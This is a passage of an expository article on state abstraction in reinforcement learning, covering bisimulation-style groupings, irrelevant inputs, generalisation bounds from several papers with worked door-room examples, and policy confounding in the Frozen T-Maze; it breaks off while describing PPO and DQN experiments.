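# State abstraction, irrelevant inputs and how well learned policies generalise to new situations

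## Policies, relevant inputs and groups of equivalent situations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. The system learns a policy, which is a rule that maps its observations to an action or to probabilities of actions. Training covers only some of the situations in which a policy will be used, so much of its usefulness depends on how it behaves in the others. A driving policy trained in one city will encounter different buildings, trees and weather in another, but most of these differences are irrelevant to when the car should brake. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives the example of a car whose camera records the colour of buildings, although the car's actions should depend on vehicles, pedestrians, signs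 and traffic lights.

A policy may cope better with new situations if it ignores inputs that do not matter to the task and treats situations as equivalent when its actions would have the same results in them. "Matter" and "same" each have several exact meanings, though, and a policy that is right to ignore an input during training can need it afterwards.

### States, observations and return

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. A state here is a full description of the situation: it is enough to predict what each action will lead to, and knowing the past as well would not help. The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

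r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ between 0 and 1. An optimal policy earns the highest expected return that any policy could earn. Write Q(s, a) for the optimal action value, the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The optimal action in s is whichever a makes Q(s, a) largest.

Few systems receive the state directly. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy receives an observation, which may omit part of the state or include much other information. When it omits part of the state, the policy can use memory, because the full history of observations and actions serves as a state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) illustrates this with the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves on an infinite grid and observes only whether its last step took it closer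 to a hidden goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). A single "warm" does not determine the goal's direction, but a few recent steps and signals narrow it down, and the agent needs to distinguish only eight movement directions to reach the goal in near-optimal time.

Camera images often hold too little and too much at once. The surplus is what gives a policy something to ignore.

### Three strengths of grouping

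A state abstraction is a function φ that maps many states, observations or histories to one abstract state. The policy receives φ(s) instead of s, so it must act the same way in all the situations that φ groups together. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that must walk down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. A grid N squares wide and M long has N × M states. The agent's sideways position doesn't affect the best behaviour, so an abstraction that keeps only the distance along the hall reduces these to M.

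When do two states belong in the same group? Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted the answers into five, which Abel restates with formulas. Three of them are enough to see how far apart the answers lie:

- Same rewards and transitions: for every action a, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and the chance of landing in any given group is the same from s₁ as from s₂.
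- Same optimal action values: Q(s₁, a) = Q(s₂, a) for every action a, good or bad.
- Same optimal action: the optimal policy picks the same action in s₁ and s₂.

A grouping is outcome-preserving if states in the same group have equal rewards and equal transitions to each group. Such a grouping is also called a bisimulation or a model-irrelevance abstraction. The definition is deliberately circular, because whether two states belong together depends on the groups they lead to. In a small world, one can find the coarsest such grouping by starting with sets of states that have equal rewards, splitting any set whose members lead to different sets, and repeating until no set needs splitting.

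One grouping is finer than another if any two states that share a group in the first also share a group in the second. States with equal rewards and transitions have equal action values, and states with equal action values have the same best action (given a fixed rule for ties), so the list runs from finest to coarsest. A coarser grouping has fewer groups, so more of what is learned in training transfers to states not seen in training. It also keeps less information. Grouping by optimal action preserves only the best action for each state, which may change if anything in the task changes.

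*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a small grid world in which these conditions give different groupings. Besides its two position coordinates, the agent has a colour and a counter, and at any time it can raise either by one in exchange for a penalty. The penalty for raising the colour grows with the current colour, and raising it never helps. Colour therefore affects the value of a bad action, so a grouping by optimal action values has to keep it. A grouping that requires only the same optimal action and the same value of that action (another of the five conditions) can drop it. Grouping by the optimal action alone also drops one of the position coordinates, and planning in the resulting abstract world produces a policy that is suboptimal in the original one.

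Merging states that share an optimal action can stop a learner from finding the optimal policy, even though the merged states can still represent it. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives an example with four states and two actions. On the first step, action A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good state, where either action gives 3. Action B gives 1 and leads to a poor state, where the better action gives 1. A is therefore optimal, with a total reward of 3 against 2 for B. On the second step, B is optimal in both the good state and the poor one, so grouping by optimal action merges them. A and B then appear to lead to the same state, and the learner picks B because its immediate reward is higher by 1. According to the theorem that Abel restates, this problem arises only when states are grouped by optimal action alone; the other four groupings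 always preserve an optimal policy.

All these conditions require exact equality, so they are little use where no two situations are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) make this point in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* and use approximate groupings instead, for which theorems can bound the loss of return. Bisimulation also has graded versions, which measure the distance between states, and some deep-learning methods use these distances as training losses.

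### What makes an input irrelevant

Grouping concerns whole situations, but a policy may also disregard parts of an observation. The most convenient model for specifying those parts is the exogenous block MDP, which *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) introduced. The paper gives the example of an agent walking along a path beside a pond. The agent controls its position on the path. It also sees ducks, ripples and changing light, which follow their own patterns. The agent's actions don't affect them, and they don't affect where it can go.

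Formally, the latent state behind each observation splits into a pair (s, ξ), where s is the part that matters and ξ is the noise. The two parts start out independent, and they evolve separately:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

No two latent states produce the same observation, so in principle an encoder could recover s exactly from the image. An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns observations into the internal representation that the policy uses to choose actions. The original definition does not restrict what the reward depends on. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact version and adds the condition that the reward depends only on s and the action, which makes ξ irrelevant to the task.

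Under these conditions, at least one optimal policy never uses the noise. Efroni and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the episode. On the last step, the reward depends on s alone, so the best action does too. One step earlier, the expected future return is an average over the next s and the next ξ. Only the next s affects that return, and the probabilities of ξ sum to 1, so ξ drops out. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first.

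This result is about the task, and the data a policy generates can look quite different. Efroni and colleagues give a two-step example. The relevant part s starts at 1, the noise ξ is a coin flip that stays fixed, and the policy switches s to 0 exactly when the coin shows 1. After one step, s is 0 whenever ξ is 1, and 1 whenever ξ is 0. The noise does not affect the dynamics, but it now predicts s perfectly because the policy's action depended on it.

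A policy can also safely ignore some inputs that are not exogenous noise. The agent fully controls the counter in the grid world of Walsh and colleagues, so the counter would belong to s, but it affects neither rewards nor anything else that matters. More broadly, a task-irrelevant input is any part of the observation that can change without affecting rewards or how the relevant parts change over time. Jong and Stone warn about judging inputs one at a time, because if a relevant variable appears twice in the input, a policy can ignore either copy but not both.

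Relevance also depends on the reward, so an input that is irrelevant to one task may be central to another. Efroni and colleagues note that when the reward is the same everywhere, bisimulation merges all states into one.

### Ignoring an input and merging situations

Ignoring the noise is an abstraction that maps (s, ξ) to s, keeping every difference in s. A coarser abstraction can also merge situations that differ in relevant inputs.

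Suppose an agent is in a room with a door. It stands in one of three positions (far from the door, near it, or at it) and the walls have one of four colours, which makes 12 possible observations. The agent can step forward, push the door or turn a key. Pushing the door when standing at it opens it, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Everything else gives a reward of 0, and an action that doesn't apply at the agent's position has no effect. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best return is 1 from the door, 0.9 from near it and 0.81 from far away.

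Ignoring colour reduces 12 observations to 3 groups. A grouping that preserves outcomes keeps all 3, because stepping forward leads to the door from the near position but not from the far one. Grouping by optimal action merges the near and far positions, since "step forward" is right in both, and leaves 2 groups. Every good policy needs position as an input, even though this grouping treats two of its values as the same.

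Jong and Stone use a less trivial example, the Taxi domain, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. Its four variables make 500 states, and the agent needs all four at some point. However, the destination affects the choice of action only once the passenger is in the taxi, so until then the policy can treat all destinations alike. An outcome-preserving grouping has to distinguish destinations from the beginning, because the destination will affect later rewards.

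The difference affects how to read an experiment. Luo and colleagues define "perfect denoising" as giving the same representation to observations that differ only in noise, and different representations to observations that differ in s. An encoder that merged the far and the near position would fail that standard, although the policy on top of it could act perfectly. Efroni and colleagues name two ways a grouping can be wrong. Under-abstraction makes clones of what is essentially one state (one for each arrangement of the ducks, say), and over-abstraction merges states that are essentially different.

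### Four kinds of change between training and test

As Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, explains, machine learning researchers distinguish in-distribution (ID) generalisation, where the test data come from the same process as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, where the process differs. Lyle adds that work on robustness to such shifts typically has to assume something about the type of shift. For state abstraction at least four types are worth keeping apart:

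- An irrelevant input takes new values. Training rooms are red and blue, and a test room is green.
- The correlation between an irrelevant input and a relevant one breaks. Suppose that in training the agent always starts at the door when the walls are blue. It can then push as soon as it sees blue, without checking its position. That is a shortcut, meaning reliance on an input that predicts the right action in training but does not determine it. A blue room in which the agent starts far away exposes it.
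- The task grows longer or larger. The room has thirty positions instead of three.
- An input's relevance itself changes. In some test rooms, the colour of the walls tells the agent that the door is locked.

A policy that ignores colour is unaffected by new colours or by the broken correlation. Strictly, the exogenous block MDP rules out the blue-room correlation, because it requires the noise and the relevant part to start out independent. Ignoring colour does not help in the longer room, where the seventeenth position is still new. Grouping by optimal action values does not help either, because every distance from the door has its own value; Mustakim and Lehnert make the same point with an endless chain of positions. A coarser rule that merges all positions short of the door would carry over. In Mustakim and Lehnert's game of hot and cold, training episodes start within three steps of the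 goal and test episodes start farther out, but the agent has the same eight movement directions in both.

When relevance changes, it is the act of ignoring that does the damage.

### The door example in numbers

Suppose training shows only red and blue rooms, all unlocked, and succeeds completely. One policy is a lookup table with an entry for each observation. Training fills 6 of its 12 entries and leaves those for green and yellow walls empty, so we assume the policy chooses at random among the three actions in those rooms. A second policy ignores colour, so it needs only three entries, and training fills them all.

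In a green room, which is also unlocked, the policy that ignores colour gets the full return of 0.81 from the far position. Choosing actions at random also opens the door eventually, but discounting reduces the expected return to about 0.47. If yellow walls mean that the door is locked, pushing does nothing, and turning the key opens the door and gives a reward of 1. In a yellow room, the policy that ignores colour walks up to the door and keeps pushing without ever opening it.

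| Room | Lookup table, random where empty | Policy that ignores colour | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or blue, seen in training | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Green, unlocked | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Yellow, locked | 0.47 | 0 | 0.81 |

The abstraction that improved the result by 0.34 in the green room does worse than blind guessing in the yellow one. The learner could not have predicted from the red and blue rooms which of the two it would meet, even with more training there. Choosing to ignore colour therefore means assuming that few enough of the unseen rooms are locked. If a share p of them is locked, ignoring colour does better on average when 0.81 × (1 − p) is more than 0.47, which means when p is below roughly 42%.

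Mustakim and Lehnert include both failures in their list of error sources. The lookup table fails because the test includes abstract states that were never visited in training. The other policy fails because its abstraction merges situations that call for different actions, so it cannot represent the optimal policy across green and yellow rooms. Walsh and colleagues suggest a cautious remedy for families of tasks, which is to solve several of them and keep every variable that mattered in at least one. They concede that the variables kept may not be enough when there are few source tasks, which is a concern with only two colours.

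Unlike a lookup table, a neural network has no empty entries, so it outputs some action in the green room. Which action it outputs depends on how its encoder learned to treat colour during training. The encoder may ignore colour, rely on it, or do something in between that nobody intended. All of these can earn the same return in red and blue rooms.

A test therefore has to compare two policies that were trained on the same experience and do equally well in training. One ignores the irrelevant inputs or merges situations with the same predicted outcomes, and the other does neither. The test measures which policy loses less return under each of the four kinds of change. The comparison is fair only if the rest of the training is the same for both and someone checks that the first policy actually uses the abstraction, for instance by altering the irrelevant input and seeing whether the chosen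 action changes.

Theorems can settle this question under stated assumptions, and experiments in small artificial worlds can test it where the experimenter knows which situations belong together. Simulated control tasks with added noise and games with misleading cues test it in networks that have to find the grouping themselves. Robots that follow the wrong visual cue and language models that make mistakes because of irrelevant text are cases where nobody could have written down the right grouping beforehand.

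## What theorems guarantee when situations are grouped

For a single task, four of the five exact groupings always preserve an optimal policy. For states that are merely similar, the guarantees are upper bounds on the return a policy can lose by acting on groups instead of individual states.

### Bounds for one known task

Abel and colleagues allow two states to share a group when a chosen quantity differs between them by at most ε for every action. The quantity may be the optimal action value, or the rewards and transition probabilities. Two other variants convert action values into probabilities before comparing them. The groups become the states of a smaller, abstract task. The reward for an action in a group is a weighted average of its members' rewards for that action, and the probabilities of moving between groups are averaged in the same way. To apply the abstract task's optimal policy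 to the original task, the agent takes the action that is best for the group its current state belongs to.

At every state s, the loss obeys

V*(s) − V^φ(s) ≤ 2εη

where V*(s) is the expected return of the optimal policy from s, V^φ(s) is that of the abstract policy, and η depends on the kind of grouping. With rewards between 0 and 1, grouping by action values gives η = 1/(1 − γ)². Grouping by rewards and transitions gives η = (1 + γ(m − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where m is the number of states in the original task. When ε is 0 the bound is 0 as well, which agrees with the older results for exact groupings.

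In the proof for action values, averaging over a group can shift an action's value by at most ε/(1 − γ). The action that looks best in the abstract task can therefore be worse than the truly best one by at most twice that amount. The policy may repeat the mistake on every step, so summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

These bounds are very loose. In the room with the door, stepping forward is worth 0.81 from the far position and 0.9 from the near one. The values of the other two actions differ slightly less between the positions, so merging the positions gives ε = 0.09. With γ = 0.9, the bound is 18, but discounted rewards between 0 and 1 cannot add up to more than 10. As Abel and colleagues note, a bound that exceeds the largest possible return is meaningless. The actual loss is zero, because stepping forward is the best action in both positions.

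Merging locked and unlocked doors gives almost the same ε. At a locked door, turning the key is worth 1 and pushing is worth 0.9, because pushing delays turning the key by a step. At an unlocked door the two values are swapped, so ε = 0.1. If most doors are unlocked, the abstract policy pushes, and at a locked door it pushes forever. Each push loses 0.1, and the discounted losses, 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.81 + …, add up to 1, the door's full value. So ε limits the loss from a single mistake, but we can't tell from ε whether the merged states need different actions.

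The bound for rewards and transitions is even looser. With only 12 states and γ = 0.9, it guarantees nothing once ε reaches about 0.0005. It also grows with the number of states, so it guarantees nothing when there are infinitely many.

### Why these bounds do not cover a new test distribution

The bound holds at every state, but the theorem assumes that the averages include the true rewards and transitions of the whole task, and that the resulting abstract task is solved exactly. A learner has data only from the situations it visited, so the bound may not cover its policy in a test that starts from new states.

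The lookup table with an entry for each of the 12 observations is also a grouping, with one observation per group, so ε is 0 and the theorem guarantees no loss. The guarantee applies to a policy computed from all 12 entries, but training in red and blue rooms filled only 6. It therefore didn't cover the trained table, which earned only 0.47 in a green room where 0.81 was possible.

A bound of this kind is never tighter for a coarse grouping than for the finest one, because the finest grouping always has ε = 0. With fewer groups, limited experience can provide data for each one, but ε does not measure this advantage. Abel argues that a good abstraction should keep near-optimal behaviour representable, be easy to construct, and shorten planning or learning. Faster learning comes closest to what is needed here, but a policy that has to act in unfamiliar situations may get no chance to learn.

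### Histories as states, and tasks that differ in where they start

Mustakim and Lehnert's theorem covers both training and test tasks. They present their work as the first theoretical model of how a reinforcement learner can generalise to larger or more complex tasks than those it trained on.

Mustakim and Lehnert's agent receives observations from a world that may have infinitely many latent states, and it treats its whole history of observations and actions as the state. In the game of hot and cold, each step combines one of four moves with one of two signals, so there are up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, histories of ten steps. If the sets of observations and actions are finite, however, one can still number all histories 1, 2, 3 and so on. Mustakim and Lehnert can therefore treat every such task as an MDP whose states are the natural numbers, and they extend the standard proofs from finite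 to infinite state spaces.

Training and testing use the same transitions, rewards and observations. Only the distribution of start states differs, and the two distributions may have no state in common.

This covers new colours, a broken link between colour and position, a more distant goal and even locked doors, all of which can be treated as changes in where episodes start. The colour of the walls and the lock on the door stay the same throughout an episode, so both can count as part of the start state. A change in the physics, such as a slippery floor, fits only if the state also includes slipperiness as a hidden variable.

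Even in a fixed world, the same history can have different consequences, because what follows depends on which latent states could have produced that history, and that depends on where episodes start. Suppose the agent cannot see colours and all training rooms are unlocked. In training, pushing works after any history that ends at the door. If the test rooms are locked, the agent needs the key after the same history.

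Mustakim and Lehnert first bound the loss of an agent that uses no abstraction. The bound depends mostly on how often the agent meets histories it never saw in training, because its actions in those histories are arbitrary. There are infinitely many possible histories and training covers only finitely many, so the agent needs a function φ that maps each history to one of a limited number of abstract states.

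Such a function is a form of memory, since it determines what the agent retains of its past. Kirtland and colleagues (2026), whose work Mustakim and Lehnert summarise, treat memory functions as abstractions over histories and classify them by whether they preserve the model of the task, the optimal action values or the optimal policy. These classes match the three strengths of grouping for ordinary states. Mustakim and Lehnert add a start distribution that can change between training and test.

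### Weighting errors by how often a policy makes them

The chain of positions that no grouping by action values can compress needs a more permissive definition. Mustakim and Lehnert call theirs a successor-weighted model reduction. It weights each situation by how often a policy visits it:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γP(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + γ²P(s₃ = s, a₃ = a) + …]

Early visits count for more than late ones, and the weights add up to 1. Up to scaling, this is the successor representation, a standard measure of how often a policy will visit each state, which explains the name.

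The definition uses two errors. The reward error A_r is the average difference, under these weights, between the reward in a situation and the reward that the abstract task assigns to its group. The transition error A_p is the average distance between the true chances of landing in each group and the chances in the abstract task. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all groups, so it ranges from 0 to 2. A grouping qualifies if both averages are below chosen limits. An outcome-preserving grouping requires both errors to be zero in every situation, and the approximate groupings of Abel and colleagues require them to be small in every situation. This definition allows large errors in situations that the policy seldom reaches.

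In the chain, an agent walks left towards a goal. Mustakim and Lehnert merge all positions short of the goal, which leaves two abstract states. Suppose the agent starts 10 steps away and γ = 0.9. In the abstract task, a step to the left has about a 6% chance of reaching the goal. This is wrong at every position, because the real step always reaches the goal from the last position and never from the others. At the last position the transition error is almost 1.9 out of a possible 2, but the agent spends little of its discounted time there, so A_p is only about 0.15.

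The weights also make the definition depend on the choice of policy. Mustakim and Lehnert point out that if the agent always walked right, it would never see a reward, and merging the whole chain into one state would qualify. Their bound for a single task therefore counts the errors under two policies, the optimal one and the one that is optimal in the abstract task:

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [A_r + (γ/2) × V_max × A_p]

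The sum Σ runs over those two policies. V_max is the largest possible return, R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward. Half the distance between two sets of transition probabilities is the share of probability that goes to the wrong groups, and landing in a wrong group can lower the return by at most V_max.

Unlike the bound of Abel and colleagues for rewards and transitions, this bound does not grow with the number of states, and it has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ). But it limits only the average loss over the start distribution, not the loss at each state. It is also hard to check in advance, because that requires knowing how often the optimal policy visits each situation, which is generally unknown before the policy is learned.

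Even on the chain, the bound is too loose to be informative. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the best possible return from 10 steps away is 0.39, which the two-state policy achieves by always stepping left. Yet the transition part of the bound alone is about 13. Starting farther away shrinks the bound, but discounting shrinks the return nearly as fast, so with γ = 0.9 the bound never rules out complete failure from two or more steps away. Although the definition permits a very small abstraction here, the bound does not guarantee that it is safe to use.

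### The bound on test performance

Theorem 1 in Mustakim and Lehnert's paper concerns the policy that is optimal in the abstract version of the training task. It limits how much return that policy loses in the test task, compared with the best policy for the test:

test loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × Σ [A_r + (γ/2) × V_max × A_p + D_r + (γ/2) × V_max × D_p]

A_r and A_p form the approximation error, which measures how well the groups represent the individual histories of the test task. D_r and D_p form the OOD estimation error, which measures how much the groups' rewards and transitions differ between the abstract training task and the abstract test task. The weights in all four terms are visits during the test, and Σ again sums over two policies, the best one for the test and the learned one. A difference between training and test therefore adds nothing to these terms if it affects only groups that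 neither policy visits.

The proof has two main steps. The first uses a known result about any policy that acts on estimated action values. Its loss is at most the inconsistency between each estimate and the real reward plus the next estimate, added up along the paths of the two policies. Here the estimates come from the abstract training task, so the inconsistency is at most the gap between that task and the real test task. The second step shows that this gap is at most the gap between the abstract training and abstract test tasks plus the gap between the abstract test and real test tasks.

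For the policy that ignores colour, all four terms are zero in a green, unlocked room, so the theorem guarantees the full return for observations that never occurred in training. If all the test rooms are yellow and locked, the approximation error is still zero because the yellow rooms all behave alike, but the OOD error is large because a push at the door earned 1 in training and earns nothing in the test. If the test includes both green and yellow rooms, the approximation error rises too, because the groups no longer represent their members accurately.

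The size of the bound is much less useful. For the yellow rooms, the bound is about 89, although the actual loss is 0.81 and no return can exceed 10.

Mustakim and Lehnert compare their result with the usual analysis of supervised learning, which also divides the loss into approximation and estimation error. In that analysis, the training and test data come from the same process, so more data reduces the estimation error. However, if an agent is trained on one task and tested on another, even unlimited experience teaches it only the training task. In their example, an agent that has learned long division may be no better at navigation, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

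The clearest positive result is for a grouping that preserves outcomes across training and test together. All members of a group then have the same rewards and lead to the same groups, so it doesn't matter which members occur in training and which in the test, and both kinds of error vanish. Training must still visit every group that the test will need, which is easier with fewer groups. This is a good theoretical reason to merge situations with the same outcomes, but the outcomes must match even in situations that the learner has not seen.

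### Four sources of error and a U-shaped curve

Theorem 1 assumes perfect knowledge of the abstract training task. A real agent trains for a limited number of steps, T, and Mustakim and Lehnert distinguish four reasons why it may then choose badly in the test:

- Type 1: the abstraction merges histories in a way that prevents the agent from representing the optimal policy.
- Type 2: training is too short for the agent to learn enough about all the abstract states.
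- Type 3: the test leads to abstract states that the agent rarely or never visited in training.
- Type 4: the abstract training and test tasks differ, so that the best action in one is wrong in the other.

In the door example, the lookup table makes a Type 3 error in a green room. The policy that ignores colour makes a Type 4 error if the test has only locked yellow rooms, and a Type 1 error as well if the test mixes green and yellow.

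Splitting groups tends to reduce Type 1 errors, but it leaves more abstract states to learn about and visit, which makes Types 2 and 3 worse. Corollary 1 attempts to turn this trade-off into a formula. Write n for the number of abstract states, k for the number of actions, and δ for the error in what the agent learned about the abstract states it did visit:

test loss ≤ O(1/nᵏ + (1 − C) × δ + C + B), where C = (n − 1)/(T + n − 1)

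The first term represents the approximation error and falls as n grows, while C, the coverage term, rises. Their sum is a U-shaped curve, with too few abstract states on one side and too many on the other. B is an upper limit on the Type 4 error.

To derive C, Mustakim and Lehnert assume that the shares of training visits going to each abstract state follow a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes every possible division equally likely. They assume the test shares follow the same distribution, independently of the training shares. The chance that T independent training visits all miss a given abstract state is then, on average, C = (n − 1)/(T + n − 1). Because the test shares are independent of the training shares, C is also the expected share of test visits that fall on abstract states the agent has never seen.

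| Abstract states | C after 100 training steps | C after 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 101 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

With 100 training steps, an agent with 5 abstract states would make about 4% of its test visits to unknown abstract states, and an agent with 101 would make half of its visits to them. If the test distribution were identical to the training distribution, the same kind of calculation would still give 0.2% for 5 abstract states and 25% for 101. Having fewer abstract states reduces these visits in both cases, and the change in distribution makes them more common.

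These are shares of visits, and the notation O(…) omits the constants that convert them into lost return. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, those constants multiply C by 200, so a C of 0.04 adds almost 8 to the bound on lost return, when the return itself cannot exceed 10. The best number of abstract states for a real task also depends on the constants, so the formula alone is not enough to find it.

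### Weak points in the argument for fewer states

The proof for the falling side of the U has a problem. The corollary's first term is 1/nᵏ, which is about 0.000015 for 16 abstract states (n) and four actions (k). The appendix lemma that should supply this term has different exponents. For rewards it gives 1/n^(1/k), or 0.5 in the same case. For transitions it gives 1/n^(1/(nk)), or about 0.96, and this rises towards 1 as n grows beyond 3, so the lemma does not show that the transition error falls.

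Some of the trade-off holds without the lemma. If every history has its own group, the approximation error is zero, and if a single group contains everything, the agent cannot vary its actions. But between these extremes, the error need not fall steadily as groups are added. With one group, the transition error is zero because every action leads back to that group, so splitting it can raise the error but not lower it. The corollary's exact curve is therefore unsupported, as is any precise optimum.

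The assumption about visits is also doubtful, because it gives every abstract state some chance of a visit, so that C approaches zero as training gets longer. In the red and blue rooms, the lookup table's entries for green stay empty no matter how long training lasts. The corollary covers insufficient training, but not the harder problem of situations that training excludes. In Mustakim and Lehnert's hot and cold experiment, agents that remember too many steps fail because they meet histories that no starting point in training produced. This weakness in the corollary doesn't always count against small abstractions, since exclusion can hurt an agent with many narrow groups more than C suggests.

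The derivation also treats T training steps as T independent draws, but the steps of a real episode depend on each other. An agent that spends fifty steps in one corner, for example, learns little about the rest of the world. The coverage result is an average over hypothetical experiments, so coverage may be much worse for a particular pair of training and test tasks.

The corollary doesn't specify how B varies with n, which may be its most important omission. If the agent observes the full state and each state has its own group, the groups' rewards and transitions are the same in training and test, because the world is the same, so there is no mismatch. Merging states with different outcomes creates a mismatch whenever their proportions change, as happens when an agent that ignores colour moves from unlocked rooms to locked ones. Coarser groupings can therefore raise B while lowering C,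 and the curve includes the full benefit of merging but omits any increase in B.

The theory also takes φ as given. Mustakim and Lehnert leave algorithms for learning such an abstraction to future work, and a neural network that learns its own memory may retain the wrong information. Wang, He and colleagues studied this problem in *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*, using simple games inspired by Atari. Each game has one version that shows the full state and another that hides part of it, which let them isolate the effect of hidden information. They found that the networks' value estimates depend on parts of the history that don't affect the reward, and that out-of-distribution situations can contaminate the memory. An earlier version of the paper, *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (2025), reports that irrelevant history can corrupt the policy itself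 as a result. These networks fail to ignore irrelevant history even though their memory has a fixed size. Training data may not correct this, because a policy's own habits can make an irrelevant part of the past look informative.

### Whether small abstract state spaces are necessary

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that confining an agent to a small, finite set of abstract states is necessary for generalising to more complex tasks, though they write that their analysis "suggests" this. Theorem 1 does not prove it. The theorem gives an upper limit on loss, so it can identify conditions under which an agent will do well. Proving necessity would require a lower limit showing that every agent with a large abstract state space does badly on some class of tasks, and the paper contains no such result.

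Their remark about histories comes closest to one. An agent can visit only finitely many abstract states in training, so it can learn a near-optimal action for every possible history only if the number of abstract states is finite. This holds for an agent that learns about each abstract state separately, as with a lookup table. It also shows only that the number must be finite, which is a much weaker requirement than being small.

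Agents that share what they learn between states can avoid the restriction. For example, a policy could receive the exact distance to the door and step forward whenever it is above zero. This policy distinguishes infinitely many distances, yet it would work as well with thirty positions as with three. Grouping the distances by the action chosen would leave only two groups, "at the door" and "not at the door", but by that standard any policy that always picks the same action after the same history has at most as many groups as there are actions, including policies that generalise terribly. The claim is therefore interesting only as a claim about how to restrict a learner, and limiting the number of abstract states is only one way to do that.

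*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) replaces a window of recent observations with a memory trace, a running average in which older observations gradually fade. A trace can take infinitely many values, but learning becomes manageable if the agent uses only smooth functions, which change slowly as the trace changes, so that histories with similar traces must receive similar estimates.

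According to AIhub's *memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025), fast-fading traces are equivalent to windows, but slow-fading ones can do much better in some environments. One example is the T-maze, where the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and must remember it at the junction. The amount of data needed to learn with windows grows exponentially with the length of the corridor, but with traces it grows only polynomially. Eberhard and colleagues' bounds apply to estimating a fixed policy's return from data collected by that same policy, so they do not cover testing in a longer corridor than the one used in training. They show that a learner can handle long histories efficiently without sorting them into a small number of groups.

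## Why training data may not show which inputs are irrelevant

A neural network that has to form its own abstraction can judge which inputs matter only by what happened in training. The main objection to learned abstractions starts here, and it has three premises:

1. A learner judges which inputs are relevant from its training data.
2. An input can be redundant in those data although the task requires it elsewhere.
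3. A policy that has discarded an input cannot respond to it later.

If all three hold, a policy that is perfect in training may fail in a new situation because of what it learned to ignore.

The third premise is true almost by definition. The first holds for any encoder that learns only from its own experience, but not for a designer who knows that wall colour is irrelevant and removes it by hand. Most of the dispute is about how often an input is redundant in training but needed later. The locked yellow rooms are one case, but there the training rooms had no locked doors. The objection is more worrying if an agent can lose a necessary input in a task that contained every relevant situation from the start.

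### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent's own behaviour can make a necessary input redundant. They call this policy confounding, and their main example is a variant of the T-maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start, and the maze has a green goal and a purple goal at the other end. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. It always sees its location but has to remember the signal.

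With practice, the agent settles on moving up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple, then taking the shortest path to the matching goal. The two routes don't overlap, so from the second step onwards an agent in the upper row must have seen green. Its location is now enough to pick the correct goal, and it can forget the signal without losing any return.

The test maze has a patch of ice in the middle that makes the agent slip between the upper and lower rows. An agent that still uses the signal can correct its course, but one that relies on location heads for the wrong goal and gets a reward of −1 instead of 1. Suau and colleagues call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation because the ice only pushes the agent onto paths it could also have taken in the original maze.

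The paper distinguishes two kinds of representation to explain what went wrong. A Markov representation preserves rewards and transitions in every state, so it is an outcome-preserving grouping. A π-Markov representation preserves them only in the states that the policy π visits and for the actions that π takes there. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the current location. Once the agent follows its two routes, the location alone is π-Markov after the first step.

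A π-Markov representation never needs more variables than a minimal Markov one, and it may need far fewer. For example, a policy that never moves the agent needs no inputs. Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy makes some of the necessary variables redundant, the resulting representation is confounded, meaning that observing a situation and creating it by intervention lead to different predictions. An agent that reaches the green goal by following its usual policy gets a reward of 1, but if someone places it there, the reward may be 1 or −1, because the signal may have been either colour.

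A policy can also make an irrelevant input useful. When an agent always starts in the same cell and follows the same route, the number of steps taken determines its location. The agent can then choose every action from a timer and ignore where it is. (The coin flip in Efroni and colleagues' two-step example became informative in the same way.) An encoder that keeps only what it needs for prediction may therefore keep the timer and drop the location, even though the agent would need the location rather than the timer in a new situation.

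### What happened in training, and what helped

Suau and colleagues trained small networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN. PPO learns only from episodes the current policy has just generated, while DQN learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that includes steps taken under earlier policies. In the T-maze, the networks received the last ten observations, so they still had access to the signal.

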